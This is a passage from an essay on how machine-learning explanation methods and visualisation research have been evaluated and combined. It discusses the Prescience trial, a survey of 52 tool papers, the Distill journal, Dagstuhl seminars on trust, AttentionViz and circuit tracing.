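| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

These are large gains on a realistic task for people who do the job every day. However, the anaesthetists saw the risk score and its explanation together, and no group saw only the score. The last column suggests that most of the gain came from the score. The anaesthetists would have done better by simply copying it than by also using their own judgement, and Lundberg and colleagues note that when they departed from the score, they were more likely to be wrong than right. As in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people don't seem to have learned from the explanation when to disagree with the model.

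In 2018 the team still planned to refine both the system and the interface before hospitals could use Prescience in operating theatres.

### How visualisation researchers test their tools

These projects are selected and mostly favourable examples. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) surveyed visualisation tools for machine learning more systematically. They gathered 414 papers from visualisation journals and conferences, found 76 that promised to help people improve a model through an interactive display and had some form of evaluation, and studied 52 of those closely. The What-If Tool is in the sample.

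| What the 52 papers reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| At least one change that someone actually made to a model or its data | 27 |
| At least one such change made by an expert user | 15 |
| The effect of a change on the model, such as its accuracy | 19 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

The goal of most of the papers was to make concrete improvements to models, but more than 60 per cent gave no evidence of improvement. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof. A team that explores a dataset for weeks and reports its three best discoveries has shown that its tool can help, but readers can't tell whether it would help one analyst in two or one in fifty. Teams rarely reported how long they had searched for their examples.

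Several habits make the findings hard to generalise. Teams often consulted a few experts while designing a tool and then asked the same experts to evaluate it, and in three papers the researchers themselves took part as experts. Only five papers involved both machine-learning experts and specialists from the field where the model would be used. Many teams relied on standard image collections that researchers had already explored thoroughly, and counted it as a success when the tool revealed a known pattern. Many displays also depended on explanation methods or two-dimensional maps whose settings can create misleading patterns. LIME's kernel width is one such setting, and a visualisation researcher who builds on LIME without examining it would be making the same mistake.

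Subramonyam and Hullman are visualisation researchers themselves, which makes their criticism more persuasive. They split the papers between them, so only one person coded each paper in detail in most cases, and some of the counts depend on individual judgement. They also had no matching sample from machine-learning conferences. The count by Suh and colleagues suggests that algorithm designers test their explanations on people even less often than visualisation researchers do, so Subramonyam and Hullman's figures are no reason to leave the work to algorithm designers. Subramonyam and Hullman conclude that visualisation researchers should report the limits of their findings and work more closely with colleagues in machine learning and human-computer interaction.

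### Workshops, a journal and a castle

Researchers from the two fields have been able to meet at several workshops. VISxAI, held alongside the main visualisation conference since 2018, invites interactive articles that explain how AI works. ICML, a machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on human interpretability in several years from 2016. Each workshop takes place at one field's conference, so people from the other field have to make a special trip.

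Distill, an online journal founded in 2017, reviewed interactive articles about machine learning as scientific papers so that researchers could get academic credit for visual explanations. Its volunteer editors suspended it in 2021. They were burning out, partly because such articles need far more editorial help than ordinary papers, and they had come to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish interactive articles on their own websites.

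Dagstuhl, a castle in Germany, hosts week-long seminars for computer scientists. One seminar brought machine learning and visualisation together, and its results included a diagram of how models, explanations and people relate. A later one, in the summer of 2022, focused on trust. *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML*, by Chau, Endert and colleagues, lists 29 participants. They included Chau, who worked on GAM Changer and TimberTrek, and Adam Perer, who helped design Prospector, but none of the inventors of LIME or SHAP.

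The organisers wanted to know how interactive displays could increase trust in AI. Some participants questioned that aim. One group coined the term "trust junk" for features that make people trust a system more without telling them anything about the data, the model or the decision. An example is a message saying that five colleagues accepted the system's advice today. The group pointed out that the same design choice can inform people in one setting and manipulate them in another, and thought it too early for general guidelines.

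Emily Wall, a visualisation researcher, argued in a talk that the technical side of trust is only a small part of the problem and that much of the rest requires methods her field seldom uses. She asked what role visualisation researchers should have. The seminar's concrete results were draft position papers, and its report describes no new experiment or tool.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

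Language models have brought work on algorithms and interfaces closer together, because the models are too large to study without software for exploring them. AttentionViz (2023), by Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues at Harvard, displays *attention*, the calculation that determines how much a model's representation of one word draws on other words. The calculation compares a list of numbers from one word, called a "query", with a list from another, called a "key". AttentionViz plots queries and keys on the same map, where pairs with strong attention tend to lie close together. To achieve this, the designers had to alter the numbers before plotting them, so here too the display was hard to separate from the computation.

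In 2025, Anthropic researchers working on *circuit tracing* replaced parts of a language model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, then traced how the substitute's components influence one another and the next word. They published the results as interactive graphs whose connections readers can follow and group, and later helped release open-source software for making such graphs from other models. The substitute plays much the same role as LIME's surrogate, so a clear graph can still misrepresent the original model. To check for this, the researchers altered components inside the original model and looked at whether its output changed as they expected from the graph. This tests whether the graph is faithful to the model, but not whether readers draw correct conclusions from it.

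### What the successful projects share, and why there are few of them

| Project | What changed | Tests | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Algorithm, with advice on colours | Inspection of 200 images | Code released |
| TCAV | Algorithm | Networks with a known answer; 50 people judged older heatmaps | One doctor gave an opinion |
| What-If Tool | Interface | Trials at work, two workshops, case studies | Engineers found bugs |
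| GAM Changer | Interface, through which users change the model | Two physicians on the team, seven data scientists | Edited sepsis model intended for a hospital |
| TimberTrek | Interface to a recent algorithm | Two hypothetical scenarios | Software released |
| Surrogate rules | Both | Benchmarks, 24 volunteers, seven experts | Bank experts explored financial data |
| Prescience | Both | Five anaesthetists | Not yet in operating theatres in 2018 |

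The projects with the most convincing results involved people who had a real problem to solve. Engineers brought their own models to the What-If Tool, and physicians helped to build GAM Changer and Prescience. It also helped to have an answer that someone could check, such as a bug in the code, a patient's oxygen level, or a network known to rely on captions. The What-If Tool and GAM Changer reached users partly because they were built into software that people already had. Having a visualisation specialist on the team seems to have mattered less, since Prescience apparently had none. These are only plausible explanations, because there are just seven projects and no failed collaborations to compare them with.

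Of the seven, only Prescience concerns SHAP itself, and none concerns LIME. LEMON, which is not one of the seven, does concern LIME, but it changed only the algorithm. Visualisation researchers in Rio de Janeiro redesigned SHAP's charts without changing its algorithm.

Lack of interest from machine-learning practitioners is probably not the main obstacle. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning, and the 27 who replied strongly favoured using visualisation to compare algorithms, tune settings and explore what-if scenarios. The survey's title was a question about how visualisation would help, which may have attracted people who already thought it would.

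Time is a more likely reason. An algorithm designer can measure an error on thousands of cases overnight, while the What-If Tool took 15 months of trials and Prescience needed anaesthetists to judge hundreds of cases. Distill's editors found that the extra work of combining research with good interactive graphics fell on volunteers.

The two fields also reward different work. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that most explainability papers at leading machine-learning conferences offer a new method and few include a user study. Subramonyam and Hullman found that visualisation journals and conferences accept new systems on the basis of case studies. A researcher can therefore build a career in either field without testing an algorithm and an interface together, and a team that spends two years on such a test may publish only one paper from it.
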